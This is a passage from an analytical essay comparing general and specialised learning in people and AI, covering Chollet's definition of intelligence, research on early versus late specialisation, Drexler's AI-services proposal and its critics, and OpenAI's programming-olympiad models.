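In Chollet's account, people are born with *priors*, or built-in assumptions, about their own bodies, the world and how to learn. Following research on infants, he includes basic expectations about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He rejects both the idea that the mind is just a collection of special-purpose programs and the idea that it is a blank slate.

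These priors make some problems much easier than others. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, apparently because they can judge it by eye. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can fit shapes together in two dimensions, struggle in three and practically cannot do it in four. People invented chess for themselves to play, so it suits them fairly well by comparison, with a flat board, a small number of objects and an opponent with a goal.

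Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved largely for life on the African savanna, yet people can swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would die at once on the surface of Venus. Human abilities are general in a limited sense, because they extend well beyond the tasks that shaped them but cover only a small part of what is possible.

Chollet also argues that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and could probably have learned other things. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers, and he says the intelligence was theirs too. Developers can also produce skill by supplying enormous amounts of training data. For a simple game, a program could store a good response for almost every situation and be unable to do anything else.

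Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For one task, his formula is roughly:

intelligence ∝ (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the learner's experience prepared it for. The full measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose two learners reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks. If one has 20 units of relevant priors and needs 80 units of experience, while the other has no priors and needs 1,000 units of experience, the first is ten times as intelligent on this measure. Nobody can calculate the exact values, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest computer programs, and no general method can find those lengths.

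Speed alone, however, is a flawed measure of learning. AlphaZero learned chess in far less time than any person, passing Stockfish after four hours, while a human master needs thousands of hours. But it used thousands of specialised chips and played tens of millions of games, so it needed much more experience than a person does. Language models are even harder to compare with people, because they have read a huge amount of text, including an unknown amount about chess. Goldfeder and colleagues want to measure how fast a system adapts, but a developer could improve that figure by moving more of the learning into pretraining.

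### What losing to an engine shows

Every chess position has a best possible result, although nobody has worked out what it is for most positions. Engines come much closer to it than people do. The gap is a measure of how well people learn one domain, not of how many domains they can learn. Magnus Carlsen would lose to the engine Stockfish, but he could take a course in chemical engineering, which Stockfish could not do.

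That people lose to chess programs is also odd evidence for LeCun's claim that people are specialists. An animal that evolved for a task should be good at it, as the desert ant is at finding its way home. A general learner in a domain it did not evolve for might well be slow and make many mistakes but still reach a useful standard, much as people do at chess.

Tasks that people can't learn at all are better evidence against human generality. Good candidates include the scrambled nerve fibres, the four-dimensional puzzles and some tasks that Yampolskiy lists, such as judging from a photograph of a retina whether someone smokes, which AI systems had learned to do by 2020. These tasks show that people are not universal learners. But a general learner only has to become competent in many domains it was not built for, and people meet that standard.

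The engines' victory is more important for someone building an AI system. The Leela network has only 240 million parameters and plays far better than general models thousands of times its size, so an engine is the better choice for anyone who needs only good chess moves. But chess suits specialists unusually well because it has three advantages that a chemical plant lacks: its rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of practice games for little more than the cost of electricity.

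## People who specialise early and people who specialise late

People who become excellent at chess spend thousands of hours on it. They could start concentrating on it as small children, or they could first try other games, sports and subjects. Whether this early breadth helps over a person's life is a separate question from why our species can learn so many things, because everyone who faces the choice already has a general capacity to learn. A child who plays only the violin, for example, could have learned the flute. Comparing people who specialise early with people who specialise late may therefore show when a general learner should narrow its training. The comparison includes no specialists that evolved for the task, so it can't show whether a general learner needs fewer resources than they would to become competent.

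### The best juniors and the best adults

In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) review 19 datasets on 34,839 top performers, including Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates in the sciences, leading chess players and famous composers. They find that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people.

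In sport, 18 per cent of juniors who competed internationally later did so as adults. They made up 28 per cent of the adults who competed internationally. Of all the people in the two groups, only 12 per cent competed internationally both as juniors and as adults.

Early success is still a good sign. Suppose there were 10,000 other young athletes for every 100 international juniors. The remaining 46 adults would all come from those 10,000, a success rate of less than half a per cent, against 18 per cent for the juniors. Güllich and colleagues report a similar gap in real data, where the odds of reaching the top adult level were about 49 times higher for international juniors than for everyone else. Most adult stars come from the other group only because it is so much larger.

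Among junior athletes, the better ones had specialised more. More surprisingly, Güllich and colleagues found that adult world-class athletes had specialised less than adults who were among the best in their own country but not in the world. This was true of every measure on which the two groups differed.

| | Better juniors, compared with weaker juniors | World-class adults, compared with national-class adults |
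|---|---|---|
| Started their main sport | Earlier | Later |
| Reached their first big championships | Earlier | Later |
| Practice in their main sport | More | Less |
| Practice in other sports | Less | More |

On average, the world-class adults had played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. The pattern is similar in science and chess. Nobel laureates made slower progress early in their careers than scientists who were nominated but never won, and had worked or studied in more fields than winners of national awards. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three over a recent ten-year period had peak ratings 48 points higher than those ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower.

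The differences are moderate. For breadth of practice, they are 0.51 in sport, 0.58 in science and 0.39 in music, on much the same scale as the effects of programming lessons. About 70 per cent of national-class athletes had therefore practised other sports less than the average world-class athlete had.

There is less evidence outside sport than the total of 34,839 suggests. The chess comparison covers only 24 players, and the review has no figure for chess players' breadth. The result for music comes from 911 operas by 59 composers. An opera was more successful if its composer had already written more works across all genres and fewer operas of the same type. This is breadth within a composing career, which is different from trying several instruments as a child.

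Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations:

- People who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them.
- Varied tasks and teaching may make people better at learning, so that they gain more from later practice.
- People who do not concentrate too early may be less likely to burn out, get injured or become stuck in a field they no longer enjoy.

The second explanation requires experience in one field to help with another, and Güllich and colleagues say that the fields need not be similar. The studies of programming and chess lessons give little evidence for such broad transfer. The other two explanations don't need transfer, so they are easier to believe.

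### How selection can create the pattern

All three explanations assume that breadth helped the best adults, but critics soon pointed out that the pattern could appear even if breadth did not help. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) compares the result with the success of short players in the NBA, the American basketball league. Being short is a disadvantage, so a short player has to be exceptionally good at something else to get into the league. Downey gives a related example in *Jumping to Conclusions*. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but people who are short and jump poorly do not become elite players, so among elite players the shorter ones tend to jump higher.

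An invented example shows how this could happen with early and late specialisation. Suppose 2,000 children take up a sport. Half specialise early, and half play other sports first. Each half has 10 children with exceptional talent, 90 with great talent and 900 with ordinary talent.

Of the early specialisers, the 10 exceptional children become world-class and the 90 very talented ones reach national class. The late specialisers end up somewhat less skilled because they start later. Only 5 of their 10 exceptional children become world-class, the other 5 reach national class, and nobody else in the group reaches either level.

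| Adult level | Specialised early | Specialised late | Share who specialised late |
|---|---|---|---|
| World-class | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| National class | 90 | 5 | 5% |
| Lower | 900 | 990 | 52% |

A researcher who studied only the top two rows would find that world-class athletes were over six times as likely as national-class ones to have specialised late. The researcher might then advise children to wait, although in this example waiting halves their chance of reaching the top. Late specialisation looks good among the elite because only exceptional children could specialise late and still join the elite.

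Statisticians call elite status a *collider* in such a case because talent and early practice both lead to it. Studying only people with elite status can create a relationship between these causes or reverse an existing one. Michel Nivard, a researcher quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), argues that early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population and that the negative relationship among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

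Selection doesn't always reverse a relationship. If talent and early practice both follow bell curves, their effects add together, and researchers choose people only by their adult performance, early practice will look less useful than it is, but still useful. The relationship reverses in the example because a late start ruins the chances of very talented people but only halves those of exceptional people.

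A reader commented on The Common Reader that a reversal could also appear if early success helps people get into the sample. A former junior star might be included despite a moderate adult career, while someone who started slowly would need a brilliant one. But Güllich and colleagues used adult results to decide which athletes were national-class, so it isn't clear that this happened in the sports data.

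The objection also has some support from real careers. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint based on simulations and long-term records of chess players and athletes, reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of something that helps people early on. The results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

Güllich and colleagues did consider two other statistical problems: relationships look weaker among people who are all very good, and extreme performers tend to be less extreme when measured again. They reply that neither problem can explain a relationship that changes direction. But a collider can change the direction, and they do not appear to have published an answer to that objection.

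The review's practical advice therefore goes further than its evidence. Güllich and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a youth football coach might encourage players to spend two sessions a week on another sport. This may be good advice, but to find out, researchers would need to follow everyone who started, including those who never became elite, and preferably assign some of them at random to the broader training.

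Even if breadth helps people reach the very top, it may not be the quickest way to become competent. World-class athletes spent fewer hours on their main sport, but spent years on other sports and took longer to reach their peak. Most employers need a chemical engineer who can run a plant safely and do not need the best one in the world.

### Choosing a field in England and Scotland

University systems provide a better test of one of the three explanations, that breadth helps people find a suitable field. In *Discovering One's Talent* (2009), the economist Ofer Malamud compared graduates from England and Scotland, where students choose their subjects at different times. He did not select people for their later success.

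English students apply for a particular subject while still at school and then study little else. Scottish students usually enter a broad faculty, take several subjects for two years and then choose one. Scottish degrees generally last four years and English ones three, but many Scots start university a year earlier, so both groups spend about the same time in education. The difference dates from the nineteenth century, when two Acts of Parliament shaped Scotland's broad curriculum.

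Choosing later gives students more time to find out what suits them but less time to build skill in the subject they choose. Malamud describes this trade-off with a simple model. Each course adds to a student's skill in one field and gives an imperfect signal of how well that field suits the student, which he calls match quality. The value of working in a field is

value = *α* × match quality + *β* × skill

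where *α* and *β* measure how much each counts.

If a degree has *N* courses and students take *n* courses in each of *k* fields before choosing one, they have *N* − *nk* courses left for the chosen field. They lose the benefit of those courses if they switch to another field for work. One of Malamud's simulations has 21 courses and two fields. Early choosers take two courses in each field first, so they lose the benefit of 17 courses if they switch. Late choosers take six in each, so they lose the benefit of only 9.

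Early choosers also know less about themselves. With the values in the simulation, experience makes up a third of a student's estimate of match quality after two courses and three-fifths after six, and the initial guess makes up the rest. Early choosers are therefore more likely to discover later that they chose badly.

If university mainly builds skill, Scottish graduates should switch fields more often, because they lose less skill by switching. English graduates should switch more often only if the benefit of a better-suited field outweighs their greater loss of skill.

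Malamud sorted degrees and jobs into 12 broad fields and counted graduates as switchers if their job was in a different field from their degree. In university records for 13,882 people who graduated in 1980, 49 per cent of those from English universities had switched in their first job, compared with 42 per cent of those from Scottish ones. In a smaller postal survey, the figures were 50 and 34 per cent.

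Some of this gap could come from students choosing their system, since a student who was unsure what to study might have gone to Scotland for that reason. Few students crossed the border, however, so Malamud also used where they had lived before university to predict which system they would enter. With this method, and after adjusting for background and subject, the gap is about 9 percentage points in his results table but about 6 in his text.

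Two further comparisons support his explanation. Welsh students choose their subject as early as English students, and Malamud found no reliable difference in how often the two groups switched. He also found no reliable difference between people with English and Scottish postgraduate degrees, which require students in both countries to choose a specific subject at the start. During their degrees, 18 per cent of Scottish students changed subject, against 7 per cent of English students, so Scots were not simply less willing to change direction. They seem to have corrected more of their mistakes before they started work.

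The survey results are less secure, partly because only 213 of the graduates were Scottish. The gap was still there six years after graduation, but in both years it was no longer statistically reliable once Malamud adjusted for where people worked. Scottish employers may have preferred applicants with a related degree, which would reduce switching regardless of what students had learned about themselves. But people may also choose where to work partly because they want to switch, so the adjustment could hide a real effect. The gap persisted after the same adjustment in the larger university records.

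Switching fields also doesn't always mean that the first choice was bad. A physics graduate who becomes a programmer counts as a switcher in the 12-field scheme, even if the job uses plenty of mathematics. Between 1980 and 1992, 86 per cent of social science graduates counted as switchers, compared with 4 per cent of graduates in health subjects. Many social science students probably never expected a job that matched their degree.

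The results still suggest that finding a suitable field is worth a good deal to people compared with gaining more skill in the first one they chose. They do not show that Scottish graduates were more competent, because Malamud did not test their skills. The theoretical paper *Incentives to Discover Talent* likewise finds that trying different kinds of work is efficient under some simple assumptions about how talent varies. But specialising becomes more attractive when people also build skill as they work.

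A poor choice of specialism may lead to a few years of lower pay rather than a whole career of it. In *Breadth vs. Depth*, Malamud found that 1980 graduates who switched to unrelated occupations earned less at first, but their pay grew faster and caught up after several years. His model implies that switching should cost English graduates more than Scottish ones, because English graduates give up more specialised training, but he found less evidence for this.

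One reason may be that skills carry over between fields. Malamud's basic model assumes that they don't, but he notes that with any overlap, students would lose less by delaying the choice. A student torn between physics and chemical engineering can spend the first year on calculus and lose little, because both fields use it. Trying both chemical engineering and law would mean giving up more.

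## Drexler's proposal of a separate AI service for each task

A chemical engineer uses the same brain to learn the subject and to do the job. Eric Drexler proposed splitting these tasks between AI systems, with some systems developing others that would each do one bounded job.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) was responding to a common picture of advanced AI as one agent that learns to do almost everything, pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable. He thought developers could get such an agent's useful abilities without building one, and so avoid much of the danger.

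Drexler's argument starts from how people already make AI systems. Rohin Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, writes that researchers usually choose a problem, define a range of possible solutions and an objective, and use an optimisation method to find a system that performs well. Drexler calls such a system a service. A translation service takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It may need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and engineering to translate well, but it has no goal to pursue between texts.

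Drexler then argues that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can also take over AI research, which consists of such tasks. By 2019 programs were already searching for better settings and designs for neural networks, although people still had to define what the programs searched through. Better components make better research tools, which find better components, so the technology can improve itself without any single system having to modify itself.

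Making a new service is also a task, so a service can do it. When no existing service can do a job, the development service trains a new system or combines several old ones. The whole collection, which Drexler calls *comprehensive AI services*, can then handle any task, even if no single service can do them all. Such a development service would amount to a general learner, so Drexler still relies on general learning but confines it to development.

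### Why a service should be narrow

Drexler sees several advantages in this separation. A translation system does not need an AI developer's equipment. Development can use far more data and computing than a single job requires, because many users share the result. A central system can learn from the millions of miles a fleet of self-driving cars covers in a day, and every car benefits. Engineers can also test a product thoroughly if it no longer changes.

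Drexler also argues that optimising a system for one task pushes it away from generality. Shah's analogy is that nobody who wanted a racing car to go fast or a bus to carry passengers would start with a "generally capable vehicle". Training can work in a similar way. If it rewards good translations and penalises the use of computing, any computing the system uses for something else lowers its score, so training tends to remove that computing.

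This argument applies to abilities that don't help with the task. But Drexler's example shows that broad knowledge can help a great deal, since a translator who understands chemistry will make fewer mistakes when translating a chemistry paper. Optimisation may therefore narrow what a system does without narrowing what it knows. For example, natural selection optimised our ancestors for the seemingly single objective of leaving descendants, and it produced people who could learn calculus.

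Drexler also compares a collection of AI services to a human organisation, which can do things that no individual can. An airline needs pilots, mechanics and accountants, and it would be foolish to train everyone in all three jobs. But people divide labour partly because they learn slowly, can do only one job at a time and can't copy their skills the way software can, so the comparison supports narrow training less than it seems to.

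### Designing a chemical plant with services

Drexler treats engineering design as a central example and holds that large design tasks consist of distinct smaller ones. He also lists the work that a development process has to do, such as interpreting requests, asking for clarification, testing systems and monitoring them in use. For a company that wants a plant to make a solvent, these ideas might work out as follows:

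1. One service interprets the request and asks for whatever is missing, such as the purity, the site, the budget and the emissions that local people will accept.
2. Another proposes chemical routes to the solvent and estimates the cost of the raw materials for each.
3. Separate services design the reactor, the distillation columns, the heat exchangers and the controls.
4. If no service can predict how an unusual catalyst behaves, the development service trains one on laboratory measurements.
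5. A coordinating service puts the parts together, and a safety service looks for ways in which the design could fail.
6. Engineers choose among several finished designs. Once the plant is running, a monitoring service compares it with the predictions and sends the results back to the developers.

Each service returns its result and stops, and none of them needs to have building the plant as a goal. The engineers can replace the distillation service without retraining the rest.

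A scheme like this is easiest to run when the subtasks interact little, but in a chemical plant they interact a lot. A reactor seldom uses up all its raw material in one pass, so the plant separates what is left and feeds it back in. If the reactor converts a fraction *X* on each pass and the plant uses 100 units of raw material an hour, the reactor must take in 100/*X* units an hour, of which the separators return 100/*X* − 100. A higher *X* needs a larger reactor but leaves less to separate. The costs below are invented, in millions of pounds a year.

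| Converted on each pass | Units returned per hour | Reactor cost | Separation cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 50% | 100 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 25 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

A reactor service that minimised its own cost would choose 25 per cent conversion, and a separation service would choose 80 per cent. Either choice makes the plant cost £3 million a year more than it needs to. A coordinating service can avoid this by getting both services' costs at each level of conversion and choosing the level with the lowest total.

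Coordinating the services is easy when they share only one quantity, because a coordinator that tries ten values has only ten cases to compare. With six shared quantities, such as temperatures, pressures and flows, trying ten values of each gives a million combinations. Engineers cope by simulating the whole plant and by knowing from experience which combinations are hopeless. A coordinator would need some of the same knowledge about every part of the plant, which would make it much less narrow than the services it directs. Drexler's scheme allows such a coordinator, but needing one weakens the idea that narrow systems can do all the work.

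### Where the skill comes from

In 2020 Richard Ngo distinguished two ways for AI to master many tasks. In the *task-based* approach, developers train a system specifically for each task. In the *generalisation-based* approach, a system learns new tasks quickly, with little or no special training, by drawing on earlier experience. Ngo compared the first to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, though people still have to build it into each appliance. The second is closer to how a person takes up a new job. Real systems can fall anywhere between the two.

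Ngo expected the task-based approach to work where data are plentiful, but argued that some important work produces too little data. His main example was running a company. A chief executive's decisions can take years to play out and depend on events that never repeat exactly, and nobody can rerun the company to test a different decision. AlphaZero's chess network learned from 44 million games. If 10,000 large companies each made 20 major decisions a year, they would take 220 years to make 44 million decisions, and the results would be far harder to interpret than a win or a loss.

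Much of chemical engineering falls between chess and running a company in how much training data is available. A simulator can produce millions of examples of distillation, but only a limited number of serious plant accidents have occurred. A safety service trained only on those accidents would learn little. People learn about safety partly by applying physics and chemistry they learned for other reasons.

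Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the discussion under Shah's summary. He asked how anyone would build a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, since there are few past cases to learn from and each technology arrived in a different society. He wrote that a general reasoner might manage it, but could then replace many of the narrow services too. Shah replied that he had no detailed account of how such a service would work, but that one possibility was to break a hard question into smaller ones until a basic system could answer them all. That might help with a new technology, although someone would still have to know which smaller questions matter.

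Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, objected to Ngo's distinction, arguing that a narrow system whose one task is to train other narrow systems could also master new tasks with little effort. Such a system is essentially Drexler's development service. If a user asked for a service that reads X-rays, it would collect the images, train a network and hand it over. The user would get the same result without anyone having built a system with broad experience.

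Ngo replied that if the parent system copies its learned weights (the numbers that training has adjusted) into the new one, the new system starts with the parent's experience. That already counts as generalisation, even though the two systems are separate. The objection is therefore strongest when the parent trains each new network from scratch.

Gleave separates human time from computing time, which makes this difference easier to see. Suppose an engineer spends an hour describing a task. One development service then trains a new network from scratch in 10,000 hours of computing, while another adapts an existing network in 10. At £2 an hour, the computing costs £20,000 for the first and £20 for the second. Either way the engineer spends only an hour, so a busy engineer might not care which one did the work. Somebody who needs a thousand services would care, because the computing would cost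 £20 million with the first and £20,000 with the second.

However, neither kind of time can replace missing data. A development service with unlimited computing still can't train a network to run companies from scratch if it has no examples and no realistic simulator. Gleave's objection therefore doesn't answer this part of Ngo's argument. An efficient way of training narrow systems works for tasks where somebody can supply enough practice, but the other tasks require experience from elsewhere.

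### Modular systems first, integrated systems later

Like Drexler, Shah expected services to arrive before a single general agent, because structured systems tend to become available sooner and need less computing. But he thought a single agent would outperform the services at most tasks once someone could build one.

Shah's reason was the recent history of AI. Researchers used to split problems such as object recognition into stages and design each stage separately. Then they found that a single network trained to go from the raw image to the answer did better. The same thing had happened with language, and Shah thought it was happening with robots. Training on the whole problem lets the stages adjust to one another. In the chemical plant above, this would mean learning directly that 50 per cent conversion is best, without a separate step to reconcile the designs of the reactor and the separators.

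Drexler held that networks trained on seemingly indivisible tasks learn to divide the labour internally. Similarly, Goldfeder and colleagues regard large models that send each piece of input through only some of their parameters as general in appearance but specialised inside. Such models are only partly comparable to Drexler's services, because developers train all their parts together and don't give each part a job that a person could name or test. Drexler's services have defined jobs and visible connections, and he thought these were much of what made them safe.

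In 2023 the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett judged that Drexler's report had neglected broadly pretrained models. Readers had come away thinking, perhaps contrary to Drexler's intent, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. That might have been sensible with the small training budgets of 2018, but it became extremely wasteful once good performance required enormous amounts of computing, because developers could pretrain one model and use it for many tasks.

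Drexler could hardly have foreseen this. Fine-tuning had become popular for language models only months before his report appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-2 shortly afterwards. Barnett thought many of the report's ideas had held up, including Drexler's prediction that there would be many AI systems rather than one that acts for everybody. But Barnett expected most of them to descend from a few pretrained models, made by the few companies that could afford to train them. A fault in one of those models could then spread to products throughout the economy.

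Barnett still expected some specialisation. A general model costs more to run than a small one, so a company that needs only translation will want to shrink the model after fine-tuning it. He thought a system doing a chief executive's job would benefit from staying as general as possible.

AI products of 2025 and 2026 support Barnett's correction quite strongly. Drexler's 2019 examples of services included translation and image recognition, which usually came from separate systems at the time. General models such as GPT-5 and Gemini now do both, and also write programs and answer questions about chemistry. A user can often get a new kind of result by describing the task and giving a few examples, without further training. This makes Drexler's distinction between developing a service and using one less clear. Shah had objected in 2019 that Drexler's argument did not deal with systems that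 learn or plan while in use.

But the products are more modular than Shah's forecast suggests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. General models also use search engines and run ordinary programs to do arithmetic. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which one Claude model plans the work and gives parts of it to other Claude models. It did 90.2 per cent better than a single model on the company's own test, but used about 15 times as many tokens (pieces of text) as an ordinary chat.

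The workers in that tool all had broad pretraining, and only their instructions gave them separate jobs. The system works by dividing labour, as Drexler proposed, but its skill comes from the kind of general learning that Barnett described. Shah was roughly right about training, but nobody has shown that one undivided agent does best at most tasks. In chess, a small dedicated engine still easily beats the general models.

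Commercial success is also an imperfect test of efficiency. A company may sell one general model because customers like asking all their questions in one place, even if a collection of small systems would cost less to run. A general model that answers one request within a fixed limit of time and computing also fits Drexler's definition of a service. The products are therefore evidence against only one part of his proposal, training every service separately.

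### Do the arguments for general workers reverse for machines?

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025), El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine revive the case for narrow systems on different grounds. They claim that the usual arguments against specialisation in human work become arguments for it when the workers are machines or organisations.

One of these arguments is that someone who repeats a single movement on an assembly line all day can become bored, lose any sense of purpose and suffer physically. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that this doesn't apply to algorithms, because we have no duty to protect their welfare. If they are right, that removes an objection to specialised machines, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer them.

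Most of the benefits that Güllich and colleagues proposed for early breadth in people likewise don't apply to a model, since it can't burn out or regret its choice of career. The exception is that varied training may make later learning easier, which developers can measure separately in machines.

The economic argument for generality applies regardless of human feelings. Companies sometimes buy their suppliers because a contract can't easily cover everything, or because two parts of a business work better together. For example, a company that makes both a phone and its operating system can fit each to the other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues answer that combining businesses can give a company too much market power and lets one failure harm many customers. They cite the 2023 break-in at Microsoft's online email service, which compromised American institutions. These are good reasons for society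 to worry about general providers, but they don't show that such providers work less well. The researchers accept that generality may be in a system's own interest if it aims to be independent and resilient.

Their statistical example also favours generality in machines from the start. Under Stein's paradox, a method that uses three or more sets of data together can have a lower average error than separate estimates, even when the sets are unrelated. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result leaves out the amount of computing required, and that pooled data create privacy risks and let attackers influence the whole system with false examples. These objections weaken the argument for generality but don't show that separate services are better.

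The claim that the arguments reverse is therefore too strong. One of them lapses for machines, and the other two remain but come with costs. The paper's better case for specialisation is about security and does not need the comparison with human workers:

- To hide personal details in training data, developers can add random noise whenever they update a model, but they must add it to every parameter. A larger model therefore makes privacy harder to protect.
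- Developers look for planted data by removing examples that seem unusual. In a model with many parameters, honest examples also differ greatly from one another, so false ones are easier to hide.
- A model that accepts longer inputs gives attackers more room to write instructions that defeat its safeguards.
- Engineers can give a narrow component only the access it needs. A model that translates documents has no need of the internet or a webcam, so someone who takes control of it can do less damage.

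The first two points count against large models trained on data from everywhere. Limiting access is different, because a company can pretrain a model broadly and still let it do only one thing. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many tasks, however it works inside. By that definition, a huge pretrained model that offers only translation is specialised. Much of their case is about what a system should be allowed to do, and is compatible with general training.

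They also appeal to the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, under which a weaker producer can still be useful to a stronger one. A general model might be better than a small program at both filtering spam and checking reactor designs. If computing is scarce, the company should still leave the spam to the small program, because filtering it would take the general model's time away from reactors. This is a good reason to use both, but it weakens as computing gets cheaper.

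The paper also warns that specialisation can go too far. Biologists use the word *hypertelia* for an organ that has grown beyond its usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer that carries them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think that automation could similarly divide software's work ever more finely, until each part fails outside one exact setting. They leave open who, or what program, should decide where one specialty ends and the next begins. In the plant above, that decision could be worth £3 million a year, because a service responsible for both the reactor and the separators would have chosen 50 per cent conversion without a coordinator.

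## General and specialised AI models in programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two models on the problems from one programming contest. OpenAI prepared the first model specially for the contest and entered it in 2024. It later gave the same problems to a newer model without most of that preparation, and the newer model scored almost twice as many points. The two models differed in more than their preparation, so the comparison is not a direct test of specialised against general methods.

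### How the olympiad works

The International Olympiad in Informatics is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. Contestants have ten hours, spread over two days, to write programs that solve six problems. An automatic judge runs each program on hidden tests and rejects it if it gives a wrong answer or takes too long.

The 2024 contest had a maximum of 600 points, with each problem's points divided among subtasks. Suppose a problem asks how many pairs of numbers in a list add up to zero. A program that checks every pair makes about 500,000 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers, which takes an instant. For a list of 200,000 numbers it makes 20 billion, which is too slow. If the organisers gave 30 points for short lists and 70 for long ones, checking every pair would earn only the 30. To earn the rest, a contestant would need a faster method, such as keeping a table of the numbers seen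 so far and looking up the opposite of each new one.

Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem and keep their best score on each subtask. About half of the contestants win a medal, and roughly the top twelfth win gold.

A model can write thousands of programs for one problem, so under these rules a developer who can pick out the good ones may do well even if most of them are wrong.

### From AlphaCode to o1-ioi

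DeepMind's AlphaCode was an earlier system built for contests. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, pretrained a model on 715 gigabytes of code from the website GitHub, then fine-tuned it on contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode wrote a huge number of programs, discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. In ten simulated contests on the website Codeforces, it finished on average in the top 54.3 per cent. Without the fine-tuning, the model could solve very few contest problems.

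OpenAI started from o1, a general language model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. To make the contest version, o1-ioi, it continued this training with difficult programming problems, with an emphasis on the language C++ and the olympiad's submission format. Its engineers also wrote a procedure for choosing what to submit:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and have the model write 10,000 programs for each. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10,000 per problem.)
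2. Have the model write 256 random test inputs for each subtask, along with programs that check whether the inputs obey the rules.
3. Run all the candidate programs on these inputs and put those that give identical outputs in the same group.
4. Score each group, using a trained scoring function and penalties for failed tests and earlier submissions.
5. Submit the best program from the best group, taking the subtasks in turn from the hardest. Once a program solves an easier subtask, use its outputs to reject candidates for harder ones.

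Grouping helps because two programs that always give the same output will probably pass or fail together, so submitting both wastes an attempt. The engineers set the penalties by replaying earlier olympiads.

OpenAI measured the effect of each stage in simulated Codeforces contests:

| System | Codeforces rating | Competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
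| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

The extra training added 134 points, which on this kind of scale is enough to finish ahead of the original o1 about two times in three. Discarding programs that failed the public tests added another 285, and the rest of the selection procedure added only 122. Much of the benefit of the hand-written strategy therefore came from its simplest part. OpenAI did not report how the original o1 would have done with the same filter.

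### The olympiad scores

The o1-ioi system competed live in the 2024 olympiad, with the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. OpenAI tested o3 on the same six problems afterwards.

| System | Submissions per problem | How OpenAI chose them | Score | Against human medal lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50 | At random (estimated average) | 156 | No medal |
| o1-ioi | 50 | Hand-written procedure | 213 | Just below bronze |
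| o1-ioi | 10,000 | No selection | 362.14 | Just above gold, with 200 times the human limit |
| o3 | 50 | Programs with the most computing behind them | 395.64 | About 36 points above gold |

o1-ioi scored 213 live, which put it in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A gold medal required about 360.

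With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi could rely on the judge's hidden tests to identify its best programs, which is help no human contestant gets. Its score of 362.14 is therefore not a gold-medal performance in the ordinary sense. But the score does show that the model could write programs good enough for gold, and that its selection procedure lost about 149 points by failing to find many of them among the thousands of others.

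OpenAI ran o3 more simply, without dividing the problems into subtasks or grouping the model's programs. For each problem, it collected 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computing.

When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both on small inputs and compared the results. For the pairs problem above, this would mean checking the fast table method against a program that tries every pair. OpenAI's engineers had built a similar check into the procedure for o1-ioi, whereas o3 learned to do this during reinforcement learning.

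### Was o3 the more general system?

OpenAI concludes that large-scale reinforcement learning can replace hand-written contest strategies. The scores support this for o3 on these problems, but they do not show that a model needs no specialised training.

The newer model had much more reinforcement learning than o1, and the version that took the olympiad problems had also learned from more recent data. OpenAI does not say how much of this training involved programming, but a model is unlikely to learn to test its own programs without a lot of practice at writing them. The clearest evidence about the effect of such practice is that o1's rating went up when OpenAI trained it further on code to produce o1-ioi.

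Separating the causes would require testing o3 with the hand-written procedure and testing a version of o3 trained without the programming practice. OpenAI reported neither test. People still wrote the rule for choosing o3's submissions, although it fits in one sentence.

The scores also don't show which system used less computing. OpenAI collected at most about a tenth as many programs from o3, but o3 may have used far more computing on each, and the paper does not give the totals.

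Both models had broad pretraining, so neither was a specialist in the way that a chess engine is. The comparison is between two ways of adapting a general learner to contests. In one, engineers wrote part of the method, and in the other, the model learned more of it. (How much pretraining on ordinary text helps a model to write code is a separate question, which researchers can test directly.)

### Contests in 2025 and 2026

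The Decoder reports that an OpenAI system scored higher than all but five of the 330 human contestants at the 2025 olympiad. That year OpenAI also tried the problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of university students compete. A program scores there only if it passes every test, so one that solves only the small cases gets no points.

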